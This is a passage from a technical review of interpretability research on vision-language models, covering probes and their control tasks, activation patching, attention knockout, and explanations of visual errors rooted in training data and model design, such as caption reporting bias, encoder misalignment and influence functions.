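Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks at seven increasing levels, the strongest of which made the outlines of objects unrecognizable. 32.2% of the smaller Qwen model's answers, 28.7% of the larger one's and 48.1% of LLaVA's stayed the same at every level. On RePOPE, a test that asks whether an object is in a picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers conclude that models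 get credit on benchmarks for answers that don't depend on the visual detail.

But a model that used the sharp pictures properly could produce nearly the same numbers on RePOPE. Suppose the correct answer to half of 1,000 questions is "no", and the model gets 93% of each half right. It would answer "no" 500 times, 465 of them correctly. If it answered "no" to everything once it could no longer make out any objects, only those 500 answers would stay the same. They would be 93% correct, while overall accuracy would fall to 50%. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the original picture.

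Removing the pictures altogether lowered the smaller Qwen model's score across the twelve benchmarks from 65.0% to 34.8%. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly found that models fell close to chance without an image, but they lost surprisingly little accuracy with a severely degraded one. The models may be relying on the general look of a scene and missing details.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

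A large enough network could learn to read the color of the traffic light from the photograph's pixels. A successful probe might therefore have learned to recognize colors itself, from activations that the decoder couldn't easily use. Saying that the model encodes the color is only interesting if the probe is simple or has passed some further check.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed such a check for text models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the internal numbers of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because these labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control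 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 neurons could also memorize most of the random labels, so its high score is much weaker evidence about what information ELMo contains.

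A control task for pictures could assign a random color to each kind of object, such as purple to all bananas and blue to all hydrants. A probe that learned these pairs would be recognizing the objects, not their colors. Neither Veikherman and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report a control task. Zhou and colleagues also used probes with two layers of neurons, a type that Hewitt and Liang found prone to memorizing.

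Both studies have other safeguards. VELens decides about color from only one score per layer, so it has little capacity to learn the task itself. It also worked for attribute values that the researchers had left out of its training. The counting probes were trained on ordinary photographs and then detected the true number of legs on altered animals. If they had merely learned to associate ostriches with a number of legs, they would have output two for an altered ostrich.

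Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the internal numbers came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the internal numbers as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly someone could transmit the labels using the internal numbers. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated formula gets a worse score, even if it is just as accurate.

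### Taking away the picture or the words

A probe may also get its answer from the question instead of the picture. For example, a probe that reads the traffic light's color from the last token of the prompt could be using a hint in the question. The simplest control is to remove the picture and run the probe again. If it does as well as before, it wasn't reading visual information.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used probes to read from Qwen2.5-VL's internal activations how concrete a word is and how easily people can picture it. The probes did better when the model was given no image or an uninformative one than when it was given a real photograph. Someone who had tested only with photographs could have concluded that the photographs supplied this information.

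Linear probes can also test whether information from the text reaches the visual tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the text instructions came before the picture, so they could influence the visual tokens. Linear probes on those tokens could identify which object the instructions referred to, with accuracy rising from about 50% in the early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers. When the researchers left out the instructions or replaced them with a plain description, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so the information must have come from the instructions.

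Veikherman and colleagues ran a test similar to an image-removal control by increasing the noise on the object. At 90% noise, VELens detected the evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors, compared with 86.5% without noise. The probe was therefore not getting the answer from the rest of the picture, though it could still have used associations with the object, as in the banana example.

As a different control, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) repeats its probing on a model with random weights to test the decoder's contribution. If a probe works equally well on that model, training the decoder did not make the information any easier to read.

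### What remains of "encoded but unused"

The evidence that models encode the needed information is fairly good for simple attributes but weaker for counts. In two open models, a simple method can often read the right color or material from the visual tokens even when the answer is wrong, and the reading depends on the object's own pixels. For counts, probes found the true number in only about half to two thirds of the errors studied.

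It is harder to show that information in the model is unused. A successful probe shows that the probe can read the information, but the part of the model it reads from may not affect the output. The decoder may then be unable to use the information without retraining, and an adapter that passed it on in another form might fix the error. In that case, calling the error a utilization failure would be correct but would direct the engineer to the wrong part of the model.

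The decoder may also lack a word for what the encoder detected. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did much better with shapes that have names than with shapes that don't, although probes found enough information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The logit lens would probably miss information about a nameless shape, so a researcher using it could mistake this kind of utilization failure for a representation failure.

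The form of the question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a LessWrong post, examines why LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" when asked whether an absent object is in a picture. Using a newer method from Anthropic for reading internal states, the post finds signs that those states reflect the object's absence. When the question offered a choice, such as whether the picture showed a lamp or a dog, the model's answers were almost perfect.

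## Experiments that alter the model's internal activity

A probe can find the color red in a model's internal numbers even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change those numbers while the model is running and see whether the answer changes. They call such a change an intervention. It is like editing the red car out of the hydrant photograph, but inside the network.

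### Copying, blocking and disabling

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. It requires two runs that differ in one respect. Suppose a model calls a red traffic light green in one photograph but answers "red" when the photograph is sharper. The researcher runs the model on the sharper photograph and saves its internal activity. They then run it on the original photograph, but replace one part of the activity, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved version. The remaining layers compute an answer from the altered activity. Repeating this for every head shows which ones can move the answer toward "red".

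The usual measure starts from a margin m, here the score for "red" minus the score for "green":

share restored = (m patched − m wrong) / (m right − m wrong)

In the earlier example of a weak visual signal and a stronger prior, the margin was 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Suppose the margin is 1.5 for the sharper photograph, and copying one head's output raises the original margin to 0.3. This restores 0.8 / 2.0 = 40% of the difference, and the answer changes to "red" because the margin is now positive. A head that raises the margin only to −0.1 restores 20%, but the answer is still "green", so a study that counts only changed answers would miss that head.

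Blocking, or attention knockout, sets the attention weights between chosen tokens to zero in some layers. If the answer changes when the question's tokens can't attend to the visual tokens for the traffic light, the model probably needed information from those visual tokens in those layers. Disabling a head replaces its output with zeros or an average. Copying tests whether a component can change the answer, while disabling tests whether the model needs it. If other heads take over, disabling a head may leave the answer unchanged even though copying its output changes it.

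Schaumlöffel and colleagues used all three methods to study how models name and locate objects. They copied activity from pictures with an object into runs on the same pictures with the object painted out. The ten most influential heads for naming and the ten for locating had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Yet disabling the naming heads also badly damaged locating, which suggests that the models identify an object before they locate it. A wrong answer about position could therefore start with a failure to recognize the object. The copying experiment used only 50 images, so the ranking of individual heads is uncertain.

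### Influential patches outside the object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also replaced the visual tokens on an object, about 8% of the total, with an average visual token. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 then named the object 19.4% of the time, down from 58.1%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered its accuracy only to 56.6%, and replacing those scored highest by integrated gradients, a heat map method, lowered it to 44.0%. The object's tokens therefore mattered most, and integrated gradients missed many of them.

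Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, seem to find the opposite. They gave CLIP a picture and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", added noise to the picture, and restored the activity of one patch at one layer. They then measured how much of CLIP's score for the match between picture and phrase was restored. Across 100 samples, this share had a correlation of only 0.062 with how much the patch overlapped the object. In six larger models, the correlation ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

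Part of this may come from the overlap measure, which divides the area shared by the patch and the box around the object by the total area they cover. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. In one example, a patch restored 72% of the score with an overlap of 0.049, so it could have been completely inside the box. But other influential patches had no overlap, perhaps because the encoder had mixed information about the object into them.

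The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed all of an object's tokens at once, after the encoder had finished, while Kumar S and colleagues restored one token at a time inside the encoder. The results for single patches also depend on how the experimenter damages the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation was 0.042 with one kind of noise and −0.022 with blur.

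### Expectation against perception

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it and given the usual color anyway. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, argue for the second explanation. They tested ten open models on recolored pictures and, in nine of the models, copied activity from a run with the ordinary picture into a run with the recolored one. Replacing the activity of every token at one layer, often near the middle of the decoder, changed 60 to 84% of answers from the color in the picture to the usual color. Replacing only the last token's activity changed 0 to 1%. The image tokens accounted for most or all of the effect, and the text tokens for almost none.

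This experiment turned right answers into wrong ones by giving the later layers the visual tokens of a yellow banana, so even a model that had not learned to associate bananas with yellow would have changed its answer to "yellow". The result shows that the later layers use the color in those tokens, but it doesn't explain why a model answers "yellow" when the tokens come from a blue banana.

A comparison of right and wrong answers is better evidence for their view. Recoloring the banana changed the model's internal activity about as much when the model went on to answer "yellow" as when it answered "blue".

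The researchers also tried to correct errors by adding the average difference between recolored and ordinary runs to every token. A more selective version used a second network to determine which features to strengthen or weaken. Accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points across three models, using the better method and layer for each. In InternVL2, this corrected 14 of about 48 errors and made three correct answers wrong. The third layer worked best for this model. The gain was 0.3 points or less at the later layer where the right color typically overtook the usual one, so changing a decision at the layer where it becomes visible can be ineffective.

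A model's expectations don't always override the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five open models a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models did well on the question about the picture but answered only 18 to 56% of the questions about the usual color correctly, mostly because they reported the color in the picture.

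The researchers then copied activity at the last token from one question to the other, keeping the picture the same. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect, most of them in the second half of the decoder. When they disabled the heads that supported the right answer, 68 to 96% of the correct answers about the usual color changed to the color in the picture, while 0.8 to 7.5% of the correct answers about the picture changed. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models report what is in the picture by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

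They also describe part of a circuit, a group of components that work together to produce an answer. Some of its attention heads control which information reaches the last token, and a few late ones directly raise the score of a color word. In Qwen and LLaVA, many of these heads shift attention from the picture to the text when the question is about an object's usual color. In PaliGemma, attention stays on the picture, but the heads take different information from it. Redirecting attention might therefore help Qwen and LLaVA but not PaliGemma.

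The size of this difference depends on the comparison. When the researchers kept the question and changed the picture, disabling the heads they had identified changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. They also used only examples where the model had answered both questions correctly, so the main experiments include no model errors. The same heads might be wrongly active when a model calls a blue banana yellow. Disabling them in such cases would test this.

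The choice of comparison also explains why the last token mattered in Lietzow and colleagues' experiment but hardly at all in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues'. Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture in both runs, so the difference had to come from the question, and by the late layers it had reached the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used different pictures, so changing only the last token left information about the recolored banana in the visual tokens, where later layers could still use it.

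Whether a model relies on the image or on prior knowledge may also depend on the feature. A blue strawberry fills many patches with unexpected color, but a chicken's third leg fills only a few, which may be why the models tested by Vo and colleagues usually gave the expected count. The finding that "vision wins by default" therefore applies to these color questions, not to VLMs in general.

### Objects recognized too late

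A model can identify a person in a photograph and name that person's spouse when given the person's name, but still fail to name the spouse when given only the photograph. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this with celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings that each model could identify. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model answered 45.3% of factual questions correctly when the question gave the name and 27.6% when the model had to use the picture. When asked for a relative of the person in the picture, models often gave that person's own name.

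A likely reason is the order of the layers. Language models retrieve many facts about a named thing in early layers, where MLPs process the tokens of its name. When the model gets a picture instead, it may not identify the thing until the middle layers, after the visual tokens have passed the layers that retrieve those facts.

To find out when the identity of a pictured person or thing leaves the visual tokens, Cohen and colleagues swapped these tokens between two pictures with different subjects, one layer at a time. After swaps at or before the middle layer, the model mostly named the subject of the other picture. In LLaVA-1.5, swaps from about layer 20 of 32 onward no longer changed the answer, so the identity must have reached later tokens by then. In two related models, swaps stopped changing the answer around layers 17 and 24. These layers are upper limits on when the identity moves,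 because some of the information may have moved earlier.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 14 vision-language models recalled facts less accurately from pictures than from text. For three LLaVA-type models, they collected questions that the model got wrong from the picture but that the language model it was built from got right from the name of the pictured subject. They then copied the early MLP outputs for the name from the language model into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same outputs to random positions.

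This supports the idea that early processing of the name was missing, but the comparison favors the main method, which chose the position by calculating where the copied activity would most help the language model's answer. The random copies were made without this calculation. The researchers also tried back-patching, a method from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study of text-only models. Back-patching feeds activity from later layers into earlier ones, giving the model a second chance to retrieve the fact. It corrected only 13% of the errors. If late recognition were the whole problem, back-patching might have corrected more, although the early layers may be unable to use activity in this form.

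Users can try a simpler version by asking the model to name the object before it answers. The written name then passes through the early layers as text. When Venhoff and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Pixtral-Large's accuracy on picture questions rose from 56% to 71%, almost matching the 72% it reached when it reasoned from names instead of pictures. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model improved from 28% to 37%, but the smaller one fell from 19% to 18%. Two Gemma 3 models were no less accurate with pictures than with names even without step-by-step reasoning, so late recognition is not inevitable.

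### Compensation by the decoder

The decoder can sometimes make up for weak visual representations from the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how well LLaVA-type models represent parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image, then used the logit lens to check how highly the part's name ranked in the visual tokens.

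Blocking this attention only in the decoder had little effect, because the encoder had already combined the necessary information. Blocking it in both the encoder and the decoder made the parts much harder to identify. But when the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the decoder made up for much of the loss, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 came close to its normal result. Testing only the decoder would have missed its ability to combine this information.

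The larger LLaVA-1.5 could fully compensate for blocked attention in the encoder's last six layers, but not in all 24. Takishita and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the first six layers. However, leaving attention on in only those six layers was hardly better than blocking it in all 24, so the middle layers seem a more likely source.

An engineer who finds a weakness in the encoder therefore can't assume it caused the error, because the decoder may have repaired it. But the repair uses some of the decoder's layers. The more attention the researchers blocked in the encoder, the later the parts became identifiable in the decoder. This delay could make it harder for the model to recall facts about an object, though the experiments did not test that.

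### Matching points across two pictures

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace an error to one step and then train that step. Zhang gave six open models two pictures, one with a marked reference and one with four options labeled A to D, and asked them to choose the option that matched the reference. Depending on the question, the match was an exact copy of a squiggle in a new position, the same point in another photograph of the same scene, or the same part of a different thing, such as another cat's ears.

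Zhang compared the models' answers with probes trained on the activity at the position where the answer begins. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Guessing would score 25%.

| Match | Model's answers | Probe at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of squiggles | 41% | 64% |
| Same point in one scene | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Same part of different things | 43.8% | 43.3% |

For squiggles, information about the right answer reached the answer position, but the model often failed to use it. After correcting for the model's preference for certain letters, the probe was still 21.3 points more accurate than the model. The gap was almost as large for outlines of familiar shapes, so the squiggles' lack of names doesn't explain it. Names raised the accuracy of both the model and the probe.

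Zhang then edited the activity along the directions that the probe reads, either removing that component or making it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than with random edits of the same size, so the output apparently didn't use the information that the probe was reading. But even a strong push directly toward a chosen letter changed only 2.8 to 3.8% of the answers about squiggles in the two models tested. Since the layer had only a little influence on the answer, the lack of an effect from the probe's directions is less surprising.

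The models failed at a different point when they had to match parts of different things. On this task the probe did no better than the model, so the answer position held no correct answer that the model was failing to output. Comparing the visual tokens at the marked points outperformed the probe by 16.3 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 25.9 in InternVL3.5-8B. The visual tokens contained the information, but the decoder compared them only weakly, and the result never reached the answer position. Repairing the output would not help with this error because the information it needs is missing there.

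### The heads that compare the pictures

These models encode each picture separately, so they can only compare pictures in the decoder, where tokens from the second picture can attend to tokens from the first. Zhang looked for attention heads in which each option attended to its counterpart in the first picture, and selected 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Blocking these heads' attention from the second picture to the first lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15.2 and 24.2 points, respectively.

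However, for 53% of the questions, blocking pushed Qwen's activity outside the range that contains 98% of its normal values. In a smaller test of 500 questions, accuracy fell by 17.4 points overall but by only 3.1 points on questions where the activity stayed in range. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from pushing the model's activity outside its normal range rather than from removing the comparison.

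Zhang's better test kept the total attention on the first picture the same but spread it evenly or shuffled it among the tokens, which left most of the activity in its normal range. This still lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on squiggles and on points in one scene, while the same changes to other sets of heads lowered it by at most 6.8. Qwen's accuracy on squiggles fell to about chance. The changes had little effect on matching parts of different things, as expected if the models hardly compared those anyway.

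Zhang then trained only the parts of these heads that determine where they attend, about 0.02% of the model's weights, on 2,000 questions about matching parts. The table compares this with training random heads in the same layers, and with training attention in every layer while adjusting a similar number of weights.

| What Zhang trained | Qwen, matching parts | Qwen, squiggles | InternVL, matching parts | InternVL, squiggles |
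|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% | 52.6% |
| The selected heads | 71.2% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 45.1% | 58.4% | 47.4% |
| Attention in all layers | 79.2% | 40.2% | 72.8% | 49.2% |

Accuracy on matching parts rose by 28.3 and 25.1 percentage points. The improvement carried over to matching points in one scene, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 93.4%. But training random heads raised accuracy nearly as much, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right ones. InternVL's accuracy on squiggles fell by 16 percentage points after the training, which suggests that it had disrupted a comparison those heads already did well.

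Another experiment gives stronger evidence for the diagnosis. Zhang copied only the selected heads' attention patterns from the models trained in all layers into the untrained models. This recovered 21 to 51% of the improvement, while copying the patterns of random heads recovered almost none. Training that could have changed any layer had therefore improved the comparison in these heads, mostly by changing the information they received. But restoring the heads' original attention from the second picture in the trained models removed only 2 to 17% of the gain, so these heads were only one of the ways the trained models reached the right answer.

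### Explaining a single wrong answer

Most of these figures are averages over many questions. A head that restores 40% of the margin on average might restore 40% on every question, or all of it on 40 questions out of 100 and none on the rest. An engineer investigating the traffic light therefore has to choose a comparison and then repeat the experiment on that photograph.

| Comparison run | What copying activity from it can locate |
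|---|---|
| The same photograph, with a question that specifies the signal for cars | Where the wording of the question affects the answer |
| A sharper version of the photograph | Where the extra detail affects the answer |
| The same photograph with the light edited to green | Where the light's color affects the score for "red" |

The last comparison can be useful even if the model answers "green" both times, because the margin may still change. But if the two margins are nearly equal, the share restored becomes unreliable. If they differ by 0.1, a meaningless change of 0.05 would count as restoring 50%.

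Comparing the original question with a clearer one is especially informative in a model like LLaVA-1.5, because a corrected answer means the original error arose in the decoder. The engineer could then copy each head's output at the last token between the two runs to find which heads make the difference. Copying the outputs of random heads would serve as a control, and checking that the activity stays in its normal range would help rule out an unnatural state. Zhang notes that copying only part of a token's activity can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

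A patch can correct the answer without revealing much about the cause. Copying the last token's activity after the final layer always restores the full margin, whether the error came from a blurred lamp, a misread question or a language prior. A patch is more informative if it changes only a small part of the network at an early layer.

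## Tracing errors back to training data and model design

Zhang found that two open models made some errors because they barely compared pictures, but this did not explain why training had left them weak at that step. Locating a fault inside a model doesn't show what in its training or design caused it. An engineer who doesn't know the cause may correct one model and reproduce the fault in the next.

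The direct way to test a suspected cause is to change only that part of the training or design, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. Researchers did this for the skewed answers in VQA datasets, but retraining a large model to test every suspected cause takes too much compute. Much of the evidence on other causes therefore comes from small models or from correlations.

### Zebra = horse + stripes

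Most VLMs combine a vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately, so the adapter connecting them has to translate between two unrelated sets of numbers. Gideoni and colleagues argue that many simple failures occur because the two sets don't match, which they call representational misalignment. They represent each concept as a vector (a list of numbers), such as the average of the encoder's outputs for many pictures of zebras. They ask when a linear map, the simplest kind of adapter, can turn every image vector into the right language vector.

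Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can send every image vector to the correct language vector if and only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the language vectors. For example, suppose zebra = horse + stripes among the image vectors. Because a linear map preserves sums, its output for "zebra" must equal its output for "horse" plus its output for "stripes". If the language vector for "zebra" also contains something about Africa that the other two lack, no linear map gets all three right.

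They then compared the two kinds of vectors. In one example, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, but the images had a similarity of −0.06. Across a large set of captioned photographs, the typical gap between image similarity and caption similarity was 3.3 times the gap between two text models. The researchers also collected pictures for 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Every text model ranked the right completion among its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time.

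These results don't prove that an adapter must fail. An analogy that holds only in text rules out an exact map from language to images, but a VLM's adapter maps images to language. The mismatched similarities rule out only maps that preserve all distances. A linear map can fit any short list of concepts whose image vectors have no exact relations, but it would work like a lookup table and might be useless for other concepts. A better test is therefore whether an adapter can handle a new concept.

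### A concept that both halves know

Gideoni and colleagues ran this test by removing a few concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, from the paired images and text used to connect the vision encoder to the language model. The encoder had learned to classify pictures of these things, and the language model could answer questions about them. The table shows how often the combined models recognized the missing concepts.

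| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches pictures with text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B, with an encoder trained only on images | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The larger model described one zebra as "a black and white striped giraffe", so it had detected the stripes but could not connect the animal to its name. More complex adapters hardly helped the small captioning model, which reached at most 2.2%.

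This is good evidence of a cause in the training data, because restoring the missing pairs removed most of the failures. It is weaker evidence that misalignment explains everyday errors, because a model may need only a few pairs to learn a concept. When the filter missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", the larger model recognized toothbrushes much more often. Any large training set contains thousands of red traffic lights, so a missing concept is unlikely to be why a model calls one green.

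To connect misalignment with known failures, the researchers trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in their vision encoders. They measured alignment by checking whether the same items were close neighbors in both the encoder and the language model. Better-aligned versions tended to do better on four tests of typical VLM failures, including the three-legged chickens and the circles and crossing lines. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero.

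The two reasoning tests make it less likely that well-aligned encoders are just better at everything. But others had retrained 26 of the 37 encoders for narrow jobs, such as detecting watermarks or guessing a person's age. That retraining could have damaged both their alignment and their ability to capture visual detail, without one causing the other. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that fixing the misalignment reduces the failures.

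### Whether scale removes the problem

Gideoni and colleagues expect the misalignment to persist in larger models because it comes from the data. A caption that calls a plain green picture "green" leaves out the shade, however large the model is. This argument is reasonable for representations, but it doesn't show that the failures will persist too, because a model may need only some of the information in a picture, and in many newer models the encoder and decoder are trained together.

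Newer results are mixed. In *VIVAS*, Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that their model with 4 billion weights scored 88.9% on the circles and crossing lines, compared with 71.9% for a Qwen3-VL model of the same size. It scored only 22.2% on altered pictures such as the three-legged chicken. The strongest closed models now answer nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. This progress makes it hard to maintain that misalignment sets a fixed limit on what VLMs can do. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that size alone is not enough, because the closed models' makers changed the data and training methods as well as the size.

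### Different pictures with nearly the same encoding

In the earlier *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) blamed the vision encoder for such errors. They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically (similarity above 0.95) but the image-only encoder DINOv2 encoded quite differently (below 0.6). They then wrote 300 questions about the visible differences in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog was facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, but most of the models got both questions in a pair right less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

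Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, such as orientation and quantity. Larger versions of CLIP clearly improved on only two of them. The types that CLIP found hard were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and another model built on CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. The researchers concluded that the CLIP encoder could be the bottleneck. But nine types is a small sample for a correlation, and some types could be hard for the encoder and the full model for separate reasons.

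Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested the explanation by comparing CLIP with VLMs that use its vision encoder unchanged. In one test, each model had to match two pictures with captions that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both pictures correctly in 1.9% of cases, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. The encoder must therefore have supplied the left-right information, although CLIP did not use it.

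The difference comes largely from the design. CLIP matches pictures with captions using one summary token per picture, and Tong and colleagues had compared these summaries. LLaVA-1.5 instead receives 576 patch tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary token, its score on the same test fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. Two pictures can have nearly the same summary while their patch tokens differ. CLIP still scored only 1.9% after training on LLaVA-1.5's data with the encoder frozen, so better data alone didn't solve the problem.

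The encoder could still cause some errors. On a version of the questions from Tong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of the pairs right, well above CLIP's 14.0% but far below people. Some of the details it missed may also be missing from the patch tokens. Still, the result fits the later estimate that most errors on simple attributes in two open models were utilization failures. High similarity between the summaries of two pictures is poor evidence that a VLM can't tell the pictures apart.

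### Details that captions leave out

The text in the training data may also cause errors. People rarely mention what seems obvious or unimportant, so a caption is more likely to read "at the game today!" than to give the number of people in the photograph. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. They searched LAION, an open collection of about two billion captioned images, for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand.

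An estimated 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture and 1.7% give a count, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Colors are also easier to learn than relations from the same number of examples, because black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same color, whereas scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and more data of the same kind did not produce these skills by default. Annotators given more detailed instructions mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often for the same photographs, and training on text collected this way improved the models. Captions that leave out such details are therefore a plausible reason for errors in counting and spatial relations. But they can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues cite an earlier attempt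 to teach CLIP spatial relations with a large set of captions rich in prepositions, which also failed.

### Training only on text

Even a detailed caption supervises the visual tokens only indirectly, through the predicted words. If two photographs of differently colored hydrants have the same caption, training doesn't reward the model for keeping the colors distinct. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models therefore keep only the details that help predict text. *DV-SFT* (2026) also identifies indirect supervision as a weakness and trains the model to predict visual tokens as well as words.

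Kan and colleagues tested this idea at the largest scale. They added 150,000 visual codes to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a kind of image patch, and trained the model to predict these codes along with the words:

total loss = text loss + 0.5 × visual loss

The visual loss is high when the model gives the correct code a low probability, so training to reduce it favors retaining details that no caption mentions. The loss was used only during pre-training, the long first phase of training, which included 2.4 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. The table compares the resulting model with one trained without the visual loss.

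| Test | Text loss only | Text and visual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object from a description (RefCOCO) | 88.1 | 93.6 |
| Visual perception in two dimensions (CVBench) | 74.2 | 80.4 |
| Circles and crossing lines | 85.4 | 88.9 |
| Altered pictures of familiar things | 18.3 | 22.2 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 94.1 | 94.4 |

The gains are largest where the model has to locate things or perceive detail, as the explanation predicts. In smaller experiments, adding a second, more detailed encoder without the visual loss did not help overall, so richer input was not enough when the training signal still came only from text. Adding the visual loss after pre-training made little difference.

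However, Kan and colleagues built their codes from two strong vision encoders, and codes learned only by reconstructing images lowered the scores. The model may therefore have improved partly by learning from those encoders, rather than by keeping details it would otherwise have discarded. Testing whether the details can be read from the visual tokens of both versions of the model would help to tell these explanations apart. Most errors on the altered pictures remained, so indirect supervision is at most a small part of their cause.

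### From one answer to single training examples

All of these explanations concern the training set or the design as a whole. An engineer may want something more specific, such as the training examples that taught the model to call this traffic light green. The obvious method is to remove one example, retrain, and see how the answer changes, but this would take a new training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

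influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the question paired with the model's answer, and L is the loss. Each gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change with each weight. H describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A high score means that removing z should make the answer less probable. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks.

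*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly across several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came from the particular cases chosen. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small text models. They removed from the training data all the sentences they could find that supported a fact or a grammatical pattern, then retrained the model. For the cases the retrained model could no longer get right, they checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, identified the removed sentences.

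For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that pattern. For facts, the share was at most 35% in one set of models and 26% in another. Many of the other sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These may have contributed to the answer, but an engineer looking for a faulty example would have to read a lot of irrelevant text. For another pattern, a simple search for matching words found the right sentences every time, while the best influence method reached only 30%.

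Researchers have also applied the method to VLMs. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, on tasks that included visual question answering. Their system, MOSAIC, ranks the training examples that influenced an answer, then divides each example's influence among internal features that correspond to phrases and image regions. Removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of Gemma's answers on one VQA collection, while removing the 256 most active features changed 8.3%.

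This shows that the features matter to the answers, but not that the training examples do. Yao and colleagues did not remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, and they list stronger validation of this kind as future work. For the one wrong answer they present, the influential examples centered on a conspicuous part of the picture associated with the mistake. An engineer could use this as a lead, but a single case can't show how often such leads are right.

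Private training data make tracing much harder, because nobody can compute the gradient of an example they don't have. Outsiders can fine-tune an open model on their own data, as Yao and colleagues did, and trace answers within that data, but they can't trace answers to the original training images and text. They also can't count how often the original captions mention a red light, the way Kamath and colleagues did for LAION. If the model is closed, only the company that owns it could trace the error.

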